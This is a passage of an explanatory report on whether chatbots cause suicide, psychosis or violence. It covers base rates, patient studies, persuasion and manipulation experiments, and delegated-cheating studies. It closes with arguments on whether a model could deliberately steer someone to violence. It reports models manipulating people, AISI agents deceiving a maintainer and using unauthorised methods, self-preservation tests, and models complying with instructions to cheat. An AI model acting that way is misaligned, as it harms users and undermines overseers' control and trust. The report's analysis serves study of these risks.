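These objections are strong against a duty to report every alarming conversation, which Bruno also opposes, but much weaker if the duty applies only after trained people have read the messages and judged them serious. When a dozen employees are debating one account, its owner is far more likely to be dangerous than the average user, and the expected harm from staying silent is also far higher. This narrower duty would probably have covered Van Rootselaar's first account. It would not have helped at FSU if, as the family's lawyer says, nobody flagged Ikner's messages.

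It is hard to say whether the current voluntary system reports too many people or too few. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate, it would report about one user in a million each year, assuming ChatGPT still has the roughly 800 million weekly users it had in late 2025. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police within six weeks, including one who had allegedly threatened its chief executive, and has published no threshold for reporting users.

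Outsiders can't judge the threshold without knowing how many accounts reviewers considered, how many referrals the police found serious, and how many later attackers the company had seen but not reported. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. Canada's bill would make companies give a regulator evidence that their safeguards work, but officials expect the bill to take about a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up.

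## How to tell whether a chatbot caused an act

British Columbia says that one telephone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Families similarly say that a relative would still be alive, or would not have killed anyone, if a chatbot had answered differently. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the evidence must come from comparing people or periods.

### What counts as a cause

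Suppose Daniel, whose chatbot agreed that his colleagues were monitoring him, resigns from his job. The chatbot clearly caused the resignation if he would otherwise have stayed. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* uses a wider definition, which it attributes to the courts. Something is a "contributory cause" if, without it, the event would not have happened or would have happened later. If Daniel was going to resign in the summer anyway and the chatbot made him resign in March, the chatbot was a contributory cause.

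Delaying a suicide can matter much more than delaying a resignation, because the crisis can pass or treatment can start to work in that time, and the person may then live for decades. For the same reason, an earlier illness doesn't rule out that a chatbot contributed. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI cites in its defence, make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but a person already in danger is also easier to push towards suicide.

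A chatbot can also change an act that would have happened anyway. Without it, an attacker might have chosen another day or another victim.

The answer to any of these questions depends on what would have replaced the chatbot's replies. With no chatbot, Daniel might have joined an internet forum for people who think they are being watched. With a better chatbot, he might have heard that a silence in a kitchen usually means nothing. His sycophantic chatbot could have done him no more harm than the forum would have, but more than the better chatbot. The forum is the right comparison for deciding whether people like Daniel should use chatbots at all, and the better chatbot is the right comparison for judging how the company built his.

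Asking what would have happened without an influence gives a strange answer when two influences would each have been enough. If a friend was also urging Daniel to resign, he might have resigned even if only one of them, the friend or the chatbot, had urged him to, and the test would then count neither as a cause. A similar problem could arise in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the attacker allegedly discussed her plans with a human accomplice as well as with ChatGPT.

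Across many users, the question is whether a chatbot raises the rate of some outcome. Suppose that 40 in every 100,000 heavy users develop psychosis in a year, compared with 30 in every 100,000 non-users who are otherwise just like them. The share of the heavy users' cases above the comparison rate, called the attributable fraction, is

(40 − 30) / 40 = 25%

The 25% is the minimum chance that the chatbot caused a heavy user's illness, provided the two groups really are alike. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* says that treating such a figure as the actual chance for any particular person is a common fallacy. The chatbot may have brought forward some of the other 30 cases, and *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* shows that risks and rates do not fully reflect cases that merely happen sooner. The chatbot may also have prevented some cases. If it prevented five, it must have caused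 15 to leave an excess of ten.

### Why the public record misleads

Both sides in the lawsuits quote selectively from chat logs that usually only the company holds in full. Press coverage is also selective, because journalists report deaths but seldom hear about conversations in which a chatbot talked someone out of a fatal act.

Early research had the same problem. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin analysed 20 press reports for a review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* because nobody had published clinical reports when he began, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*. Some psychosis researchers complain that the press exaggerates AI's role in causing the illness. Morrin replies that reporters drew attention to the phenomenon much faster than scientists could have. Press reports are a reasonable way to discover that something happens, but not to measure how often.

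A harder problem is that illness may lead to chatbot use. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has a patient who showers a lot when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Heavy chatbot use could likewise be a symptom, he says in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 and compared those who had many distressing psychosis-like symptoms with everyone else. The two groups were equally likely to have tried generative AI. Among those who had, 22% of the higher-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the others, and 46% saw it as a therapist, compared with 22%. In the higher-risk group,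 17% agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3% of the others. The survey took place at a single point in time, so the symptoms may have led to the use, the use may have worsened the symptoms, or loneliness may have led to both.

People seeking help also turn to chatbots. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health had almost twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice about it. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* reports that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and that psychosis most often begins at those ages. Many young people would therefore develop psychosis soon after confiding in a chatbot even if chatbots had no effect.

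### How many cases to expect by coincidence

About 900 million people use ChatGPT every week. Even if it had no effect on them, many would kill themselves, become psychotic or kill someone each year. The table estimates how many by applying general rates to a group of that size. The suicide and homicide rates are for 2021 and come from the World Health Organization and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, respectively. The psychosis rate comes from a large meta-analysis.

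| Event | Yearly rate per 100,000 people | Expected among 900 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | about 9 | about 81,000 |
| New psychotic disorder | 26.6 | about 240,000 |
| Homicide | about 5.8 | about 52,000 |

These estimates are rough, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, income and country, and the homicide rate counts victims rather than killers. But coincidence would still produce a steady supply of cases unless the estimates were hundreds of times too high. Even if only one user in 100 talks to ChatGPT at length about personal problems, and those people face only average risks, about 810 of them would die by suicide each year and 2,400 would develop a psychotic disorder. Many would have written to ChatGPT about their distress beforehand, because they use it to discuss personal problems.

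The number of known cases is poor evidence of whether chatbots cause deaths. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 810 more people would die each year, far more than the lawsuits describe. That increase would still be very hard to detect in national statistics, which can change by several percent for other reasons.

The same is true of psychosis. According to a post by lennxa, the blogger Scott Alexander used a survey of 4,156 people to estimate how many develop "AI psychosis" each year. His estimate ranged from one in 100,000 on a strict definition to one in 10,000 on a loose one, which would be 9,000 to 90,000 people among 900 million users. If the strict cases were all additional, they would raise the rate of new psychotic disorders from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000. That increase is well within the uncertainty of the meta-analysis's average, which ranges from 22.0 to 31.7.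 The loose estimate would add ten cases per 100,000, which hospitals would be much less likely to miss, but many of those people may never see a psychiatrist.

Excess cases of psychosis would be easier to find by looking only at chatbot users. If chatbots cause psychosis, it should be more common among heavy users than among light users who were equally healthy beforehand. It should also rise after people start using a more sycophantic model and fall when that model is withdrawn. If chatbots only make psychosis start earlier in people who would have developed it anyway, cases should rise and then dip, because people who would have fallen ill later have already done so.

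Coincidence explains why someone who died had also used ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain what ChatGPT wrote, such as a message advising a suicidal boy to hide his plan.

### OpenAI's estimates

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how many of ChatGPT's weekly users, then about 800 million, showed signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
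|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.2 million |

OpenAI's figure of 560,000 covers people whose messages suggested a possible emergency, whether or not they wanted help. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* misdescribes them as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help.

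Some of the 560,000 users flagged were probably well. OpenAI says it has to accept false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. If its software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000. Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. Multiplying by 52 to get a yearly total would count people again for each week they were flagged.

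Even accurate figures would not measure causation, because they describe what people wrote and not why they wrote it. Someone may tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts because it has made those thoughts worse, because they were already in despair, or because talking helps. Far fewer people die by suicide than show signs of planning it. At the general rate, about 1,400 of 800 million people would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all of them had written to ChatGPT about it that week, they would be only about one in 870 of the people showing such signs. To find an effect, OpenAI would need to know how many similar people show the same signs without using ChatGPT, or when using a different version.

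### Studies of patients

A team led by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The notes on 126 patients, dated up to June 2025, contained one of these words. For 38 patients, the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, and six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. But 32 patients seemed to use chatbots in ways that might help them, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

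In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. An undercount is likely, though staff will have missed helpful uses too. He also thinks part of the increase over time came from staff becoming more aware of the technology.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues added comparison groups in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026). They searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way, and grouped them by the part AI played.

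| | Chatbot use worsened the psychosis | Neutral chatbot use | AI appeared only in a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| In their first psychotic episode | 61% | 18% | 29% |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| Earlier outpatient treatment | 86% | 94% | 79% |

The high share of first episodes is the most interesting result. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026) that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. They can always get an answer from a chatbot, which may explain the high share. But doctors may also look harder for a trigger in new patients than in those who relapse after a long history, and that would produce the same pattern.

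The study gives little support to the idea that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic. The raters thought the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of the 28 cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. Most of the 28 people had received treatment before.

The comparison also cannot show that chatbots worsen psychosis, because the researchers put patients in the first group only if their notes already described worsening. The researchers point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but that period makes up more than half of the study, and both chatbot use and doctors' interest in it grew during those months. The similarity that Bergson and colleagues see between their rate of 0.013% and OpenAI's estimates means little, because they counted patients whose doctors had written about a chatbot over more than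 three years, while OpenAI counted users and messages in a week.

The largest collection of cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that the group gathered through its website, about half of them from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones, which fits the idea that flattery played a part. Four reports described a suicide.

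Only five reports described harm to others, and the raters agreed poorly on which ones did (Cohen's kappa of 0.27). Neither hospital study lists violence among its outcomes. The research on patients therefore provides much less evidence about violence than about delusions.

These reports can't show how common such harm is, because people came to the website to report it and nobody checked their accounts. The form also shaped the answers. About 55% of people writing about themselves mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of those writing about someone else, but the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about diagnoses. A journalist who spoke only to families could easily conclude that nearly everyone affected had been well before.

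*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* had better material, because its researchers could read what 19 users and their chatbots wrote. But they recruited people who felt harmed, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Some participants came through the Human Line Project and others through journalists, so the press, the survey and the logs may agree partly because they include some of the same people.

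### What would settle the matter

The logs would be most useful for establishing the order of events. If a user's messages were already delusional on the first day, the chatbot did not start the delusion, though it may have made it worse. UCSF and Stanford University plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could show whether heavy use tends to come before or after the first symptoms. Companies can already search millions of conversations, as Anthropic did with 1.5 million from Claude, but they can't normally see which users were later hospitalized.

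Researchers would then need to follow people over time, comparing heavy users with light users who had the same age, sleep problems and psychiatric history at the start. Psychosis is rare, so the groups would have to be large. At the usual rate of new psychotic disorders, a one-year study would need roughly 90,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about six million in each to detect a 10% rise. Only a large company working with a national health service could realistically run such a study, and users would have to agree to share very private messages.

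An easier test is to check whether harms increase after a model changes. Of the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a date, most placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. OpenAI released a short-lived sycophantic update that April, but it also introduced memory across conversations that month, so even a real increase would not show which change was responsible. The website also began collecting these reports in August 2025, so the cluster may partly reflect that recent events would have been freshest in people's minds.

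The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 may be more useful, because all its remaining users lost it on the same day. If psychiatric admissions fell among them in the following months, but not among people whose chatbot had stayed the same, that would be fairly good evidence that the model had been doing harm, though not conclusive, since losing a companion can cause distress.

A randomised release would be better still. Giving people a model that the company expected to harm them would be wrong, but a company that introduces a new safeguard gradually could choose at random who gets it first. It would have to measure users' health, though. The drop in substandard replies that OpenAI reported in 2025 describes only the model's behaviour. Counting alarming messages from users could mislead too, because people may just stop mentioning suicide to a chatbot that lectures them about it.

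Individual cases can remain uncertain even when the chat logs are available. López González describes a woman treated at UCSF who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot told her, "You're not crazy." It also told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but then said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. She had never been psychotic before, but she had barely slept for days, took prescribed stimulants and was inclined to magical thinking. She had also urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy" to find him. Her doctors had the logs and still could not say whether she would have become ill without the chatbot. Researchers can rerun a conversation with a different model, but that doesn't show how the person would have responded.

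## Experiments on how far AI can change what people believe and do

Experiments on volunteers can show how people respond to a chatbot, but only for acts that an ethics committee will allow, such as signing a petition or giving away a pound.

### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people. They ran one experiment for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India). Depending on the subject, participants first marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they supported a policy, how they would divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred.

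About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges. In one version, the researchers secretly gave the model a side to argue for and told it not to deceive anyone or make up facts. In the other, they told it to pursue its hidden goal with specific manipulative tactics.

Participants then marked their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. The first was to sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser, which cost nothing. The second was to use some or all of a small bonus to donate, invest or buy a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

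| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
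| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The figures for changing sides cover only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the AI. The others count as having strengthened their view if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

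Gemini had by far the largest effect on financial opinions. On health, the version with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its safeguards on medical topics. The health cards, which looked like reviews by other users, were also unusually persuasive.

Actions changed less than opinions. Gemini clearly beat the cards on only two of the six measures of action, signing the petition and investing the bonus. The petition measure counts only signatures for the AI's side, so part of the increase in signatures may reflect the change in opinions.

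The study also mainly compares talking with reading, rather than manipulation with honesty. Someone who spends several minutes asking questions about a fund may change their mind for good reasons.

To measure Gemini's propensity to manipulate, the researchers had another model check its replies about policy for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no such instructions. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably on any of the four policy outcomes. These rates are approximate, because the checking model was accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

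Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in people's views, so these tactics may have backfired. Attacks on an out-group and doubts about other sources of information were associated with larger changes. These are only correlations, and a model may use guilt because the person is already resisting. Still, ChatGPT allegedly cast doubt on everyone else in its conversations with Soelberg, and Gemini allegedly did the same with Gavalas.

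The results also varied by country. Participants in India were more likely than those in other countries to commit to an action on policy and health, although fewer of them had strengthened their views. A company that tested its model only on Americans would have missed this difference.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for people. When the researchers had a language model play the participant, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, about twice the rate with real people. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) that simulated users accepted a malicious assistant's advice 36% of the time after a longer exchange, up from 15%.

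### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. The study ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, raised people's agreement with its position by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

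The researchers then measured what made models more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, apparently the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

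Picking the best of at least 12 candidate replies made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone who wanted a persuasive chatbot would therefore not need to use a leading company's model or get past its safeguards.

The small gain from tailoring is reassuring because it suggests that information about a person doesn't yet make models much more persuasive. But the models in these experiments had only details such as a person's age, party and reasons for their opinion. The result may not apply to companion chatbots, which may have more intimate information, such as what a user is ashamed of.

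The models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims, but their claims were then less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

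The false claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. A model that has to produce 20 or more claims in a few minutes may run out of good ones.

### Newer models against debaters and fundraisers

The strongest results so far come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people in typed conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. The best human group was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

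The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but their results didn't significantly improve. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it can make, and participants could barely tell which persuaders made false ones.

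In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to a fundraiser increased the average gift by about 7p, and talking to Claude by about 21p.

Most of the effect wore off. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. However, people who talk to a chatbot every day don't go months between conversations, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

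### Changing minds and getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 adults in the UK and found no sign that the AIs best at changing people's opinions are also best at getting them to act. In the second of its two experiments, participants who talked with an AI for about seven minutes were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies.

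The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but the signatures it produced came mainly from people who already did. It was better at encouraging people to act on views they already held than at giving them new views that led to action. This fits Chail's case, where the chatbot approved a plan he had brought to it, more closely than it fits the idea of a chatbot turning a contented person into an attacker.

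AI also seems to have less influence when the action takes more effort. In the first experiment, participants could click a button up to 100 times to raise more money for the cause. The AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

### Advice to cheat and orders to cheat

None of these acts was wrong. To study wrongdoing, researchers often ask people to roll a die in private and report the number, and pay them more for higher numbers. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but honest reports should average 3.5.

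In *Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues gave some participants a short piece of advice before they reported the result of a die roll. GPT-J, an early language model, wrote some of the advice and people wrote the rest. Without advice, the average report was 3.98, above the honest average of 3.5, so some people were already cheating. AI advice that encouraged dishonesty raised the average to 4.59, more than doubling the excess. Advice to be honest had no effect. Human advice had about the same effect as the AI's, and telling people that a machine had written the advice made no difference.

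That last finding matters for policy because labeling AI systems as AI is one of the most common proposals for protecting users. However, participants had little to gain, and the loss fell on a research budget. The advice may also have mostly given an excuse to people who already wanted the money.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), a better-known study, reverses the roles by having the human instruct a machine that reports the die rolls. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write the machine an explicit rule for each number and about 15% when they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

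The 15% figure overstates the dishonesty, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Someone who turned it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main results held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead. A plausible explanation is that people cheat more readily when they don't have to ask for it explicitly. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one participant's instructions to the AI: "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

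This study is therefore more relevant to Krook's scenario, in which a user tells an agent to make money and doesn't ask how, and it doesn't show an AI corrupting anybody. Köbis and colleagues report that when participants gave written instructions to cheat as much as possible, three of four language models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction was the most effective remedy.

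The researchers also gave the instructions to people and paid them to comply. About half of those told to cheat as much as possible refused, and many refused even when the instructions had been written for a machine. Many strangers would probably also refuse an AI agent that hired them and openly told them to do something dishonest, which gives the agent a reason to hide the dishonesty from them.

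### Milgram's obedience experiments

A few pence were at stake in these studies, whereas a man's life appeared to be at stake in Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with research on learning, and had them give a man a stronger electric shock each time he answered wrongly. The shocks were fake and the man was working with Milgram. In the best-known version, the volunteers could hear recorded protests from the next room, and 65% still went on to the maximum of 450 volts, according to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*.

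*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. Obedience depended on eight features of the situation, including how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, how far away he stood, and whether other people urged the volunteer to disobey.

A chatbot can be as directive as Milgram's experimenter, but most users would not see it as having the authority of a Yale scientist. Gemini was also inconsistent with Gavalas, repeatedly telling him that it was only playing a role. But a user who has withdrawn from family and friends has nobody nearby to urge them to disobey.

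Milgram eventually concluded that obedient people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of the authority. Many psychologists now doubt this. *Shock Treatment* opens with Tony Lagouranis, a former military interrogator whose therapist offered him Milgram's theory to ease his guilt. He rejected it because it implied he'd had no choice.

*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists several other explanations: people are reluctant to defy an authority openly, the situation takes them by surprise, and they tend to continue what they have started. The psychologist Stephen Reicher and others argue instead that participants went on because they believed in the scientific project and wanted it to succeed.

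If people obey because they stop using their own judgement under an authority, a chatbot might only need to sound authoritative enough and give an order. If they obey because they believe in the project, the chatbot would first have to convince them that the harm served a good purpose. Gavalas's father alleges something closer to the second process, with weeks of talk about captivity and war before any order.

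Researchers can't settle this by repeating Milgram's experiment with a chatbot giving the orders, because no ethics committee would approve it. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, replaced the victim with a virtual character. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, had pairs of volunteers take turns giving each other real but only mildly painful shocks.

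### From a petition to an attack

The modern experiments differ from a real act of violence in several ways, and these differences don't all point in the same direction.

Experiments with small stakes make AI look more powerful than it is. Signing a petition takes a minute and breaks no moral rule, while carrying out an attack would horrify most people and could get them imprisoned or killed. In the petition experiments, AI's effect on opinions did not predict even its effect on signatures, so using signatures to predict something as different as violence is mostly guesswork. Milgram's results are the main reason not to dismiss the risk altogether, because they show that in the right setting, a single session is enough to get many ordinary people to do something apparently lethal.

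The experiments probably understate AI's influence because the conversations were short and the volunteers had no feelings for the program. The volunteers typically exchanged about half a dozen messages with it, while Gavalas and Gemini exchanged thousands. But more time can also make manipulation harder, because the user has more chances to notice contradictions and relatives have more chances to step in. The experiments also paid people to pay attention. This exaggerates what a chatbot could do to someone who doesn't want to talk to it, but not what it could do to the user of a companion chatbot, who comes back without being paid.

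Average results hide how AI affects the few people who matter most here, those it might lead into harmful acts. Suppose one person in 100,000 would attack somebody after a certain kind of conversation. A study as large as Google DeepMind's would have about a 90% chance of including no such person, in which case it would find nothing even if researchers were allowed to test for violence. A model can also treat those few people differently from other users, as the therapist model trained by Williams and colleagues did.

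In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the model what to argue for. The experiments therefore measure how persuasive a model can be when instructed, and provide little evidence about how often it would try to persuade people unprompted. This can happen, since AISI's agents put pressure on a software maintainer without any such instruction.

### Manipulation in safety tests

Some rules already treat manipulation as a separate risk. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where this causes significant harm or is likely to. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should test for the risk of harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind included results from its experiments in the safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro.

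Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's rules define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, which a developer can't observe before release. They want developers to measure attempts at manipulation as well. But attempts predict effects poorly, so a developer that wants to know the effect also has to test on people, which is slow and expensive.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in 2025 from the framework it uses to track severe risks. There is a reasonable case for this, since persuasion has no obvious threshold at which it becomes catastrophic, its effects fade, and getting people to listen is often harder than convincing them. But later experiments, in which AI beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers, make the decision harder to defend.

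If such a framework included persuasion again, its tests would also need to go beyond short conversations about policies and investments. Akbulut and colleagues name mental health, companionship and romance as subjects for future work, and most of the deaths that families blame on chatbots involved conversations of those kinds.

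## Could a model deliberately lead a person to commit violence?

Neither the persuasion experiments nor the lawsuits settle whether a model could set out to get someone hurt. By the earlier working definition, it would do so deliberately if it pursued an end, picked a person's violent act as the means, and adapted when the person resisted. The argument that this could happen needs five premises:

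1. A model can pursue an end that a person's violent act would serve.
2. It would choose to use a person for that end.
3. It can reach someone susceptible.
4. It can influence that person enough for them to act.
5. Refusal training, monitoring and other people would not stop it.

All five have to be true of the same system at the same time, but the evidence comes from different systems. Evidence for the first two comes mostly from agents with tools, and evidence for the next two comes mostly from chatbots that people confided in. For example, AISI's agents had a goal, but the people they deceived weren't attached to them. Gavalas was deeply attached to Gemini, but nobody has shown that Gemini had a goal.

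### An end that violence would serve

AISI's agents were trying to solve a hacking challenge, and AISI describes their deception as a by-product of pursuing that task. In theory, an ordinary task could also lead a system to violence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some sub-goals help with almost any final goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Staying on is one example, because a system can't finish its task once it is switched off. If someone were about to switch it off, harming that person could help it finish the task.

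*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties like these. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Agency, self-preservation and strategic deception were each graded "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence exists but has serious weaknesses. The grade doesn't imply that the risk is small. In one self-preservation test of 16 models, for example, the scenario let a model keep its goal only by committing the harmful act. The assessment covers models released up to mid-2025, so it is limited evidence about current ones.

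Some researchers doubt that such tests reveal goals. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot plays characters and has no agenda behind them. When a chatbot plays twenty questions, for example, it doesn't settle on an object at the start, so if the player regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits its earlier answers. A chatbot that says it wants to survive may likewise be playing a character from science fiction, where machines often turn on people to save themselves.

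In *Lessons from a Chimp*, written at AISI a year before the institute's own incident, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of the experiments. They argue that researchers often told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, gave it a conflicting instruction, and then reported what it did as scheming. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it learns that another is better. They think some alarming results about shutdown reflect the same kind of conflict, with a more menacing story.

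These are good reasons to distrust invented scenarios, but they don't refute the premise. Shanahan and colleagues point out that an agent with email or a bank account can do real damage while playing a role. They also wrote mainly about models before further training by reward, and that training can favour whatever behaviour gets a task done. AISI's instructions did not suggest deceiving anyone.

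Another objection is that models only serve goals that people give them. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says of the AISI incident in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that the agents repeatedly chose methods their operators had not authorised. Both can be right, since people set the goal and the model chose how to pursue it, which is all the premise requires.

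As of the end of 2026, there is strong evidence that models can pursue a goal over many steps. There is very little evidence of a model pursuing a goal that violence would help it achieve, and it comes from scenarios that researchers built to make a harmful act attractive.

### Choosing a person as the means

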